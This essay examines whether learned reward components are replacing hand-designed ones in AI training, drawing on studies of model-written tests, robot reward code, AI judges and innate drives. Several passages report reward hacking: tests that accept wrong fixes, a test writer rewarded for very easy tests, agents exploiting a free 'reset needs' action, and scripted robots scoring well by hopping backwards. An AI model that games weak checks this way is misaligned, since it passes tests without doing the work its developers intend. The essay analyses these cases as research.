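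Errors in environments like these can be very common. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked model-built web environments could be completed within a limited number of steps. An agent gets no reward on the other tasks, however good it is. Training worked better once the researchers had verified the environments. *VerifierBench* (2026), which has coding agents write pass-or-fail verifiers and then tests them, found that some verifiers rejected every case, including the correct ones.

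*Agent World Model* (2026) dealt with such errors by bringing back an AI judge. Its environments were also synthetic, and their flaws sometimes made pure code checks reject successful attempts. A language model was therefore given the results of the code checks and made the final decision. This trained better agents than code or a language model alone. But when GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, the rewards had a "flip rate" of 9.2%, whereas a fixed program would normally give the same verdict every time. For the forecast, this is a small example of a learned component taking over the final decision from an explicit one that was too brittle.

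#### Human tests have errors too

Tests from human-run projects are also unreliable, which makes these figures look less bad by comparison. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks. When a language model flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit concluded that the tests rejected a correct fix in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Two families of models agreed on 963 of these.

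Tests can also be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for wrong fixes that the tests accepted in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. It first flagged 14 tasks, but three were false alarms, leaving 11 (22%). It also lists 28 verified flags from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the number of known gaps depends partly on how good the auditor is.

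It's hard to tell from these figures whether people or models write better tests, because some count flawed tasks and others count flawed environments, and a task with dozens of tests has more chances to contain a bad one. But the figures do undermine one argument for hand design, that a test suite is trustworthy because a person wrote it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks.

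#### Training the test writer

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the third procedure. Its method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. CURE also runs the programs on the problem's ground-truth tests, and treats a program as correct if it passes all of them.

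A generated test gets a positive reward if every correct program passes it, equal to the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, its reward is negative, and the penalty is the number of wrong programs that pass. Suppose ten of the median programs are correct and the other six return the upper of the two middle values:

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward for the test |
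|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] gives 2 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 6 | +6 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 6 | −6 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards tests that are correct and catch wrong programs. But this works only if the ground-truth tests include a suitable list of even length. If they don't, CURE counts all 16 programs as correct, so there are no wrong programs to catch and all three tests get a reward of zero.

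The reward comes from a formula for how well a set of tests separates correct programs from wrong ones. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes all the correct tests and none of the incorrect ones. It then passes a share p of the tests, and a wrong program passes pa + (1 − p)b. The correct program's average lead per test is

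μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is above zero, adding enough tests makes it nearly certain that the correct program will pass more of them than the wrong one. The chance of the wrong ranking shrinks roughly as e^(−μ²m/8) or faster, where m is the number of tests. But if a model only tests odd-length lists, the wrong median program passes every correct test, so a = 1, μ can't be above zero, and adding more such tests doesn't help.

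Test accuracy rose a lot in training. These are the percentages of generated tests that were correct on five sets of programming problems:

| Problem set | 7-billion-parameter model, before → after | 14-billion-parameter model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 26.5 → 54.8 | 27.8 → 73.3 |
| MBPP | 35.8 → 79.4 | 72.8 → 91.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 → 57.7 | 35.7 → 81.4 |
| CodeContests | 26.7 → 62.6 | 43.8 → 86.0 |
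| CodeForces | 18.9 → 45.6 | 20.7 → 82.3 |

Even after training, between 8% and 54% of the tests were wrong, depending on the model and the problems. Correct tests also missed many bugs. In a shorter run with the larger model, wrong programs passed 36.5% of the correct tests. The figure was 42.2% when the reward only checked that correct programs passed, because the model also gets that reward for writing very easy tests.

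CURE's main training rewards programs using ground-truth tests, not the generated ones. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had a smaller CURE-trained model write the tests that rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved about as much as one trained on ground-truth tests. The generated tests count as learned under both the author test and the fitting test, but the model that wrote them had been trained with ground-truth tests, which therefore still influenced the reward indirectly.

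Other projects train two models against each other. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which trains one model to write tests that catch bugs in a second model's code, while the second learns to pass them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reportedly wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. *Code-A1* (2026) also trains a coder and a test writer as adversaries. These methods need a way to keep the tests correct, because a test writer can defeat any program by writing a test that requires a wrong answer.

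### Reward code for robots

Researchers have tested model-written rewards more thoroughly in robotics, where they can train a policy on each candidate and measure how well it does the task. In the Eureka round described earlier, all eight reward functions passed the initial code checks, but the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. A developer who asked for only one reward function could have got the one that never worked, and would have had to train a policy on it to find out.

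*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six search methods using BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in one framework so that researchers can compare them fairly. Across up to 21 simulated tasks, REvolve performed best overall, and the others were hard to rank. REvolve keeps several groups of candidates and creates new ones from the best.

The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

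- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under the candidate reward, not the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the training results
- using task success as the fitness
- showing the language model its last four turns

Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. A separate test used 16 candidates per search. On seven of the ten tasks, it hardly mattered whether the language model wrote all the candidates at once or revised them over several rounds. On the other three, writing them all at once did worst. On many tasks, then, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing among first drafts.

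#### Do the searches rediscover human rewards?

BIRD also provides some evidence on whether models pass on human conventions. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the task's hand-written reward, which the language model never saw. This measure ignores differences that don't change which behaviour is best. On a set of robot-arm tasks, rewards from the four methods were about 0.2 to 0.3 away from the hand-written ones, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the language model's rewards resembled the human ones from the start.

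This may be because the model learned how people write rewards, or even saw these particular benchmarks in training. It may also be because any sensible reward for pressing a button gives credit for approaching it. But over five rounds of search, the distance from the human reward fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Being closer to the human reward also didn't predict a better policy. So the convention argument is more plausible for a model's first draft than for the changes selection makes to it.

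#### When the score is the problem

These searches select for whatever the score measures, and in most of them people wrote the score. In BIRD's small human study, raters' task-completion scores correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, but at 0.36 on patient-assistance tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Of 73 ratings of how naturally the humanoid moved, 70 were zero.

The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning had caused the humanoid's strange movements. They scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained policies, so the fault was in the hand-written score. Two raters from the same team are a very small sample, but most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a natural walk.

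Li, Tan and Wang (2026) present ARBO in *Beyond Scripted Search*. The method lets a frozen language model read the full record of earlier attempts and decide what to try next, but deliberately prevents it from running the evaluation or changing the recorded scores. They argue that older searches waste most of their results. In a tree search over seven tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. On ten tasks with robotic hands, ARBO's average success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of the other methods. ARBO makes the search more efficient, but a person still has to choose the score.

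*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which gives a language model a description of the robot and its goal. The model writes candidate rewards, works out how to measure success, and writes code to measure it. It does the last two steps three times, and the three resulting programs vote on which candidate is best.

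LEARN-Opt and Eureka were each run ten times on five simulated tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the simulator's hand-written one at balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet, but neither method could consistently beat the hand-written reward for a running humanoid. For both methods, the average of the ten runs was worse than the hand-written reward on all five tasks. The language model was GPT-4.1-nano, which is small and cheap, so a stronger model might have a better average.

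Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten runs using measures they had chosen themselves, such as the angle of the pole or the robot's forward speed. A developer who had only LEARN-Opt's own measures might not know which run to keep, which matters for claims that the process is fully automatic.

#### Training the reward writer

Most of these methods leave the language model unchanged. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise the model's candidate reward functions in a search tree, and say that training the model directly on the results would be "impractical and costly". Testing each candidate takes a full training run and gives the model only one score to learn from.

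Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, made this practical by giving the model much less to write. In their method, DERL, people first write a few simple measures called primitives, and a model with only half a billion parameters then combines them with arithmetic. Each formula is used to train a policy, and that policy's success rate on held-out tasks is the reward for the model that wrote the formula.

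For text-based household tasks, one primitive records whether the agent succeeded, and the other three average the quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. The writer could propose, for example,

reward = success + first × (middle / 2) − last / 3

An agent that succeeds with step averages of 0.5, 1 and 0 would then get 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

On the hardest household tasks, whose types were left out of training, policies succeeded 29.7% of the time when rewarded only for success, 30.5% with a plain average of the primitives and 65.0% with DERL's formula. The strongest earlier method, which uses a hand-designed reward for each step, reached 56.3%. In mathematics, averaging the primitives lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, while DERL's formula raised it to 60.5%. Cheng and colleagues also report that the trained writer beat both frozen language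 models and random search with the same primitives and computation.

DERL is probably the clearest case of a learned reward written as an explicit formula, since optimisation produced both the formula and the model that wrote it. But people wrote all of the formula's primitives, as well as the success check that guided the search. The model can drop a harmful primitive but can't invent a new one.

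#### Code fitted to human recordings

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written rewards on real robots. People provide a few minutes of recordings of successes and failures at a task. Coding agents then write a program that tells the two apart, and revise it to make it faster and more accurate. For inserting a pin into a hole, the final program checks the pin's alignment on camera, the gripper's height and the force. The program then stays fixed while the agents use it to improve the robot's policy without human help.

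This is very close to a reward model trained on labelled examples, except that the result is a program rather than a neural network. People decide what counts as success by choosing the recordings, and a search determines the rest. If they put recordings of a half-inserted pin among the successes, the agents would presumably write a program that rewards half-inserted pins. An engineer could read that program and might spot the mistake, which would be much harder with a neural network. Applying the author test would show only that no human wrote the program, not that human judgement went into the recordings.

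## How far back to trace human design, and whether the answer comes in degrees

In ENPIRE, a search produced the program that rewards the robot, but people chose the recordings that guided the search. The program looks learned if we consider only how its code was produced, but more like human design once we consider what the search was meant to match. Nearly every learned reward depends on earlier human choices like this, so a rule for classifying rewards has to say how far back to trace them.

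### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, wanted to explain why animals find certain things rewarding, including play and exploration, which don't feed them. They treated an animal's reward function as the result of a search for high fitness, which is the idea behind the short formula for the compute test. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a fuller version that includes the environments the agent may live in. In slightly simplified notation, the best reward function is

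r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{w ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩} [F(h)]

where

- A is the learning agent, including its algorithm and settings
- R is the set of reward functions that the search considers
- w is an environment, drawn from a distribution P over the environments in which the agent should do well
- h is the history of what the agent observes and does in w over its lifetime, while it learns from the reward r
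- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number
- the two E's take averages, over environments and over chance events within a lifetime.

To evaluate a candidate reward, the researchers sample an environment, let a new agent learn in it with that reward, and measure the agent's fitness over its whole life. They repeat this many times for each candidate and choose the one with the highest average fitness.

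In one experiment, the agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Every function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

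A reward that copies the fitness is always among the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse, and it can do far better. In a second experiment, the agent had to find food without being able to sense where it was. Agents rewarded only for eating achieved an average fitness of 1.1 over 10,000 steps, because they kept returning to places where they had found food before. Agents that moved at random achieved 60.5. Agents given the best reward, which came mostly from doing things they hadn't done recently, achieved 408.7.

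Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain this kind of gain in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* as compensation for an agent's limits. As Singh and colleagues point out, an agent with a long enough life, a stable environment and a good enough learning algorithm could reach the fittest behaviour with a simple reward for fitness. This complicates the forecast, because more computation helps a search find better rewards but may also produce agents that need the search less. The fitness measure could then serve as the reward, and if a person wrote it, the reward would be hand-designed again. OpenAI's Dota agent that was rewarded only for winning was a small step in that direction.

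### The question returns one level up

The thirst penalty came from a search, but Singh and colleagues say they "directly specify" the agent, the fitness and the environments. They chose to base fitness on eating. The penalty is therefore learned relative to a fitness measure that people chose. Another search could find a better measure, but that search would need a fitness measure of its own.

If the fitness is a written benchmark score, somebody wrote a formula for how far the robot walked or whether the drawer opened, and there is little left to trace except that person's reasons.

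Tracing human design takes more steps when a model supplies the fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes methods that never use the benchmark score when searching for a reward and instead have a model rate task completion from video frames. A person still wrote the task description, and the model's standards come from its general training. The benchmark score can still affect how such a method searches. The researchers used benchmark scores on four tasks to guide the semi-manual search over designs that produced one of these methods, ERA-U.

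When a person watches robots and picks the best one, her judgment serves as a fitness function that nobody has written down. One could trace that judgment back through her instructions and her schooling to her ancestors. Her instructions are worth tracing because a developer could have worded them differently, but going back to her schooling rarely tells the developer anything useful.

### Innate drives

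Tracing further back eventually leads to natural selection, where the reward is something no one designed and no one learned. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes how this might work for the fear of spiders. The genome can build a brain circuit that sends a negative reward when a large spider is in view. It can't build a similar circuit for when a person has reason to think a spider is nearby but out of sight, because no simple sensory signal identifies that situation. With only the first circuit, a frightened person could close her eyes and soon learn to feel fine.

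Byrnes's solution is a learned predictor that feeds into the reward signal. It detects the resemblance between seeing a spider and suspecting one, and triggers a real negative reward in both cases. If he is right, even an innate drive has a part that the person learned during her life, attached to a detector that she didn't learn. His account of the circuits is a hypothesis, but there is good evidence, some of it reviewed by Singh and colleagues, that people and animals don't learn all their drives. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. A reward that an animal has learned to associate with food fades unless food keeps following it, whereas the appeal of exploring persists. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

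The five tests handle such drives badly. The author test counts them as learned because no human wrote them. The fitting test excludes them if its clause about purpose requires someone to have a purpose, although "search against a score" describes natural selection fairly well. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) objects to calling evolution a form of learning, because if "learning" covers all change over time, rock formations are learned too. That seems right, and the dispute is easy to avoid by saying what changed and over what period. For example, natural selection shaped the spider detector over many generations, and the child learned the predictor in a few years.

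Innate drives are also the only rewards considered here for which nobody chose what counts as fitness. AI developers can't copy this, because even someone who simulates evolution has to decide how the simulated creatures die and reproduce.

### A search over four drives

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a search for artificial drives that shows how much people still choose. The agent moves around small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. It has four needs, each relieved by one kind of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or changing the state of a door or box. Every need has a level h between 0 and 1, and the total drive is

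V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where the w's are weights. The agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Suppose the need to pick things up has a weight of 0.8 and stands at 0.5, and a pickup lowers it to 0.2. The reward is 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.04), or about 0.17.

The search set three numbers for each need: its weight, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. It compared candidates by how often, on average, the agent succeeded while learning two of the puzzles. On a third puzzle, which the search had not used, the winning drives worked better than training on the task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus, or the best drives from a random search with the same budget.

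The search chose twelve numbers, and Metoyer chose nearly everything else, including the four events, the formula, the two puzzles and the measure of success. Even defining a pickup took some thought, because a pickup that completed the puzzle didn't count. On the two puzzles used in the search, the drives from the random search did about as well as the winner. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the human-designed set of candidates, though the random search also kept only its best result.

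A reward from Metoyer's earlier work had hand-designed needs to explore, grasp and open. On the third puzzle, only picking up a key relieved the need to grasp, and only opening the locked door relieved the need to open. Agents with this reward solved the puzzle in all 20 runs, while agents with the searched drives solved it in 4 of 20. On another puzzle, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, the searched drives did better. The two rewards also differed in how their needs grew back, so the choice of events may not explain the whole gap.

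The human choice of test puzzles also affected which drives the search favored. Metoyer later added a free action that set every need to zero, so an agent could collect the reward for relieving its drives without doing anything useful. On one puzzle, the average success rate during training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than with no added drives. None of the puzzles in the search had such an action, so the search did not select for drives that could withstand it.

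### Two rules that go too far

If any human input, however far back, made a reward hand-designed, no reward used in AI would count as learned, and the forecast would be false whatever developers did. Metoyer's drives would be hand-designed because he chose the events, InstructGPT's reward model because contractors ranked the answers, and ENPIRE's program because people picked the recordings.

One could also count a reward as learned if any part of it is trained. A company might write a 300-page rulebook for marking answers, down to the points lost for each kind of error, and have a language model apply it. This reward would count as learned because the language model is trained, even though people had made almost every decision in it. The forecast could then come true just because developers found language models convenient for marking.

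People argue by both rules, though neither is much use. Those who call AlphaZero free of human knowledge overlook what people built into it, and some of their critics treat anything people built in as a refutation of that claim.

### Does human design only move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that learning shifts human work elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images. People built its front end so that it could recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn this from scratch would take far more computation.

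Brooks also discusses a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. Training the network on a huge set of labelled pictures might fix the problem, but Brooks says that putting the knowledge into labels is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He calls the claim that humans are no longer involved "sleight of hand".

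Marcus makes a similar case about AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go "starting *tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. Marcus notes that the programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, a convolutional network and a method of searching through possible moves. For Go, they also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. They left this out for chess, where it isn't true, a choice that required human knowledge of both games.

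Their argument applies to rewards at least as well as to networks. In InstructGPT, people wrote labelling instructions, screened the contractors and ranked the answers, though they didn't write a formula for a good answer. Brooks would presumably say that people were still designing the reward, but through the rankings.

The best answer to both critics is that human design does move to other parts of a system, but the amount can shrink in the process. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who calls himself an outsider to the field, compares AlphaZero with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on detailed chess knowledge, such as the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture another pawn. Experts had added many of these features after studying games that earlier versions lost.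 AlphaZero had no such hand-made features, and the same general method learned chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero's few general design choices, which work for many games, therefore do not contain "just as much" human knowledge as Deep Blue's thousands of choices specific to chess.

Marcus expected that a system for both board games and Atari video games would probably need more built-in machinery than a system for either. DeepMind's MuZero later learned both kinds of game, though it kept the built-in search that he had emphasised. His more general warning still seems sound, because a short list of built-in parts that is enough for games may not be enough for everything else. He also questions whether a shorter list is better in itself, since a young ibex on a cliff is safer with some innate sense of how to walk than with an excellent ability to learn from falls.

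Whether learning a reward reduces human work or only moves it depends on the case. Christiano and colleagues got a backflip that was hard to program from less than an hour of comparisons, so the work shrank as well as moved. With InstructGPT, nobody knows how much work an equally good hand-written reward would have taken, or whether anyone could have written one. Brooks is right that the whole cost should count, but he claims "just as much" without measuring the amount.

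### Classifying each level separately

A better rule is to classify the reward, the process that fixed it and the measure that guided the process separately, without letting the answer for one decide the answer for another:

| Reward | What fixed its content | What guided that process | Who chose the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's plus or minus one | programmers wrote it | their aim of winning at Go | the programmers |
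| Metoyer's drives | a search over twelve numbers | success on two puzzles | Metoyer |
| Eureka's button-pressing code | selection among a language model's drafts | the benchmark's score | the benchmark's designers |
| InstructGPT's reward model | fitting a network to rankings | contractors' judgement | OpenAI's researchers |
| A child's urge to explore | natural selection | survival and reproduction | nobody |

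This avoids both rules that go too far. Metoyer's choice of puzzles doesn't make the twelve numbers hand-written, and using a language model to apply the 300-page rulebook doesn't make the rulebook learned. It also explains why Mathewson could tell his colleagues to stop writing rewards by hand and still expect rewards to come from people.

The forecast is about reward components, so the relevant column is the one on what fixed the reward's content. This answers the objection that the rule avoids the question by giving a row of answers to people who want to know whether a reward is learned. Adding a few words after "learned", such as "by fitting to contractors' rankings", prevents most of the confusion.

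A more serious problem is that the levels aren't always separate. In Metoyer's search, a person chose the formula and a machine set the numbers in it, so one reward function contains both human and machine choices. CURE trains a single model to write both programs and tests, and each affects the training of the other. Such cases require dividing a level into parts or describing a loop, which two careful people could do differently.

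The rule also needs a stopping point. A practical one is to trace back only to choices that the people building the system could have made differently. These include the benchmark score, the labelling instructions and the choice of judge, but not the contractors' upbringing or the evolution of their brains. This limit is a convention, but it keeps the choices that a developer can change and that an investigator could ask about.

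The table doesn't measure human effort, so we can't use it to answer Brooks. The relevant column could list a reward as learned even if people spent more hours on labels than they once spent on code. We would have to count those hours to know whether this has happened.

### Would a percentage do better?

Classifying levels still leaves some cases undecided, especially when a written constitution and a trained judge produce a score together. It is tempting to replace the yes-or-no answer with a share, such as 80% text and 20% judge. In some cases, one can calculate exactly that. Suppose two judges score the same output under two constitutions:

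| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Text 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average of all four scores is 0.5. The averages for the two texts are 0.7 and 0.3, each 0.2 away from the overall average, so the variance due to the text is 0.2² = 0.04. The averages for the two judges are 0.6 and 0.4, so the variance due to the judge is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is 0.05. The text accounts for 80% of it and the judge for 20%.

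Now suppose that Text 1 says "prefer cautious advice", Text 2 says "prefer bold advice", and the output tells a patient to wait a week before seeing a doctor. Judge A thinks waiting is cautious because it avoids unnecessary treatment. Judge B thinks it is bold because the illness might get worse:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both texts average 0.5, and so do both judges. On this calculation, neither the text nor the judge accounts for any of the variance by itself, although changing either one moves the score by 0.6. All the variance comes from their interaction, since the effect of the text depends on the judge, and there is no sensible way to divide that variance between them.

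The biologist Richard Lewontin raised this problem for genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) discusses the paper as part of Lewontin's case against biological determinism, which often relied on estimates of how much of a trait was genetic.

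The 80% in the first table describes differences among a set of scores, so it doesn't mean that 0.64 of the 0.8 came from the text. That score required both a judge and a text for the judge to apply. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes that biologists widely accept a similar point about a single organism, where it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit. Across a population, though, one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation.

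#### The share depends on the alternatives

The 80% also depends on which text we compare with Text 1. If we replace Text 2 with a light rewording of Text 1 that scores 0.78 with Judge A and 0.58 with Judge B, the variance due to the text drops to 0.0001, while the variance due to the judge stays at 0.01. The text's share falls from 80% to about 1%, although Text 1 and both judges haven't changed.

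How often each text is used also matters. If 99 of every 100 scores use Text 1 and the rest use the original Text 2, with the two judges still equally common, the text's share is about 14%. A company could truthfully report that its judges caused nearly all the variation in its rewards simply because it had rarely changed its constitution.

Another measure, from the philosophy of biology, is causal specificity. A cause is specific if different settings of it produce different effects. A radio's tuning dial is highly specific because each position can bring in a different station, while the power switch only turns the sound on or off. In 2015, Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity by how much we learn about the effect from knowing how someone has set the cause.

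In the first table, the four scores are all different, so if the four combinations are equally likely, identifying the score takes two bits of information (two yes-or-no answers). Knowing the text gives one bit and knowing the judge gives the other, so the two contribute equally, whereas the variance calculation gave 80% and 20%. The results differ because the information measure depends on how well the scores can be told apart, not how far apart they are. In the second table, knowing only the text or only the judge gives no information about the score, but knowing both determines it.

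Griffiths and colleagues also showed that specificity is well defined only once someone says how probable each setting of the cause is. Their measure therefore depends on the alternatives considered, as the variance share does. That dependence is fine if a developer has real alternatives in mind. If she is choosing among three drafts of a constitution and two judges, she can score the same outputs with all six combinations and find out which choice matters more for her, though she can't present the result as a fact about constitutions in general.

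She would also need to vary both. Gaebler and colleagues used three models as judges but only one constitution, so their results fill a single row of such a table. With noisy scores, she would need many more outputs to reliably detect an interaction than to detect a similarly large difference between two texts. In a small study, she could easily miss an interaction and report a neat split that doesn't exist. Publishing the whole table of scores is safer. In the first example, the table shows that switching from Text 2 to Text 1 raises the score by 0.4 with either judge, which is more useful to know than the 80% figure.

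## Whether the forecast can still be tested

Clune wrote that learned solutions "eventually" replace hand-designed ones, and Mathewson told his colleagues to stop writing rewards by hand. Neither gave a date or named the systems that would show whether he was right.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how predictions like these escape refutation. "Might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the context, and a forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can always say that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Clune's word "eventually" already allows the second defence, since his forecast would not be refuted even if every developer were still writing rewards by hand in 2050.

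### What a testable version needs

Forecasters check a question with the clairvoyance test, which goes back at least to a 1988 article by the decision analyst Ron Howard. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, but has no judgement, could answer it without asking what you meant.

*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide to writing research questions, quotes two that even a clairvoyant would struggle to answer: whether the US will decline as a world power, and whether an AI will exhibit a goal "not supplied by its human creators". Narrower questions can partly replace the first, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. The second, which is close to the question about rewards, is harder to fix. Even if the clairvoyant knew every line of reward code, every label and every judge's verdict,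 she couldn't say whether humans had "supplied" the goal.

To pass, the forecast would need:

1. A named population of systems. Game-playing agents, robots and chatbots get very different rewards.
2. A date.
3. A classification rule that everyone fixes in advance. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "hardcoded knowledge" as an example of an ambiguous term, next to "AGI", and "hand-designed" is no better.
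4. A meaning for "replace".
5. Public evidence, so that someone other than the developer can check the result.

The fourth requirement can reverse the answer. *CLR-voyance* (2026) trains language models to support decisions about hospital patients. Its standard reward adds three components with equal weight: a judge's score on a rubric, a check of the answer's format and a check of its tags. The rubric score is the sum of the points for every item the judge ticks, including negative points for mistakes, divided by the total positive points available. For example, if an answer earns items worth 5 and 3, misses one worth 2 and makes a mistake worth −4, its score is (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

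Only one of the three components uses a trained network. But if the model learns to get the format and tags right every time, the two checks add 2 to every answer's total. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with its group's average, which also rises by 2, so the checks cancel out and only the judge's scores still affect what the model learns. A forecast that "most" of the reward will be learned could then be false if judged by the number of components but true if judged by their effect on training.

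"Replace" could also mean that learned components give better results, whether or not anyone uses them. *RUBAS* (2026) tested this on a small scale while training AI agents to behave safely. A judge scored several dimensions of behaviour, and the researchers weighted the scores using either weights the judge made up for each task or one fixed set they had chosen by rule of thumb. Across three models, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and usefulness changed by a point at most. The researchers kept the fixed weights, partly because they were simpler and easier to reproduce. The differences are small, but on this reading they count slightly against the forecast.

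### Changing a definition to save the claim

Nobody fixed a classification rule when Clune and Mathewson wrote, so people on either side can still choose one that suits them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos named a version of this move "monster-barring" in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963), a dialogue about a theorem in geometry, Euler's formula. Under this formula, V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

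A pupil called Alpha offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two. Alpha then joins two pyramids along an edge, which makes a single surface with a sum of 3, and Delta adds a clause to the definition to exclude it. Alpha sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which the formula holds. Nobody could then refute the theorem, but it would no longer contain any information about shapes.

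A believer in the forecast could treat DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards the same way, by calling them answer checks rather than proper reward functions. The believer might then dismiss the next counterexample as "just formatting", until eventually only learned components counted as components. Sceptics can cheat in the opposite direction, by stretching "hand-designed" to cover the choice of which contractors to hire. Delta accuses his opponents of this kind of stretching and denies that he contracts concepts himself.

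The teacher in the dialogue suggests comparing the rival definitions and looking for a counterexample that even the strictest of them admits. Alpha finds one, a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is zero. A format check is the same kind of counterexample for rewards. DeepSeek-R1 earned reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A person wrote that rule, ordinary code applies it, no optimisation fixed its content, and a faster computer gives the same result. The claim that learned components have replaced all hand-designed ones is therefore false today under every test, so we can reject it without first settling what "learned" means.

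Another pupil prefers to restrict the theorem to the shapes for which it holds. This is more respectable, and Mathewson does something similar when he accepts that people may keep hand-coding preferences that are easy to code. But he would have to say beforehand which preferences are easy, because otherwise any hand-written reward that survives could be called an easy case afterwards.

### Four versions of the forecast

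Each version below is about open-weight language models released in 2029 whose developers list their reward components. "Most" means more than half of those components.

| Test | Version of the forecast | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fitted networks compute most components | Developers keep adding small coded checks |
| Author | Humans did not write the criteria, tests or code in most components | People go on writing the rules that matter |
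| Fitting | Optimisation for this purpose fixed the content of most components | General-purpose judges are good enough without it |
| Compute | Most components get better when developers add computation and nothing else | Improvements still need new labels or new criteria |

The substitution test has no row because applying it takes an experiment. To classify a reward model, someone has to change the labels, refit the network and score the same outputs again. For an AI judge, they have to swap both the text and the judge. An outsider would need the labels, the judge, its exact prompt and a sample of the outputs from training, and developers who release a model's weights don't have to release any of these. Outsiders can sometimes run a less demanding version if the rubric is public and the judge is an open-weight model. For most training runs, though, nobody could check a forecast based on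 this test until the developer ran the experiment and published the results.

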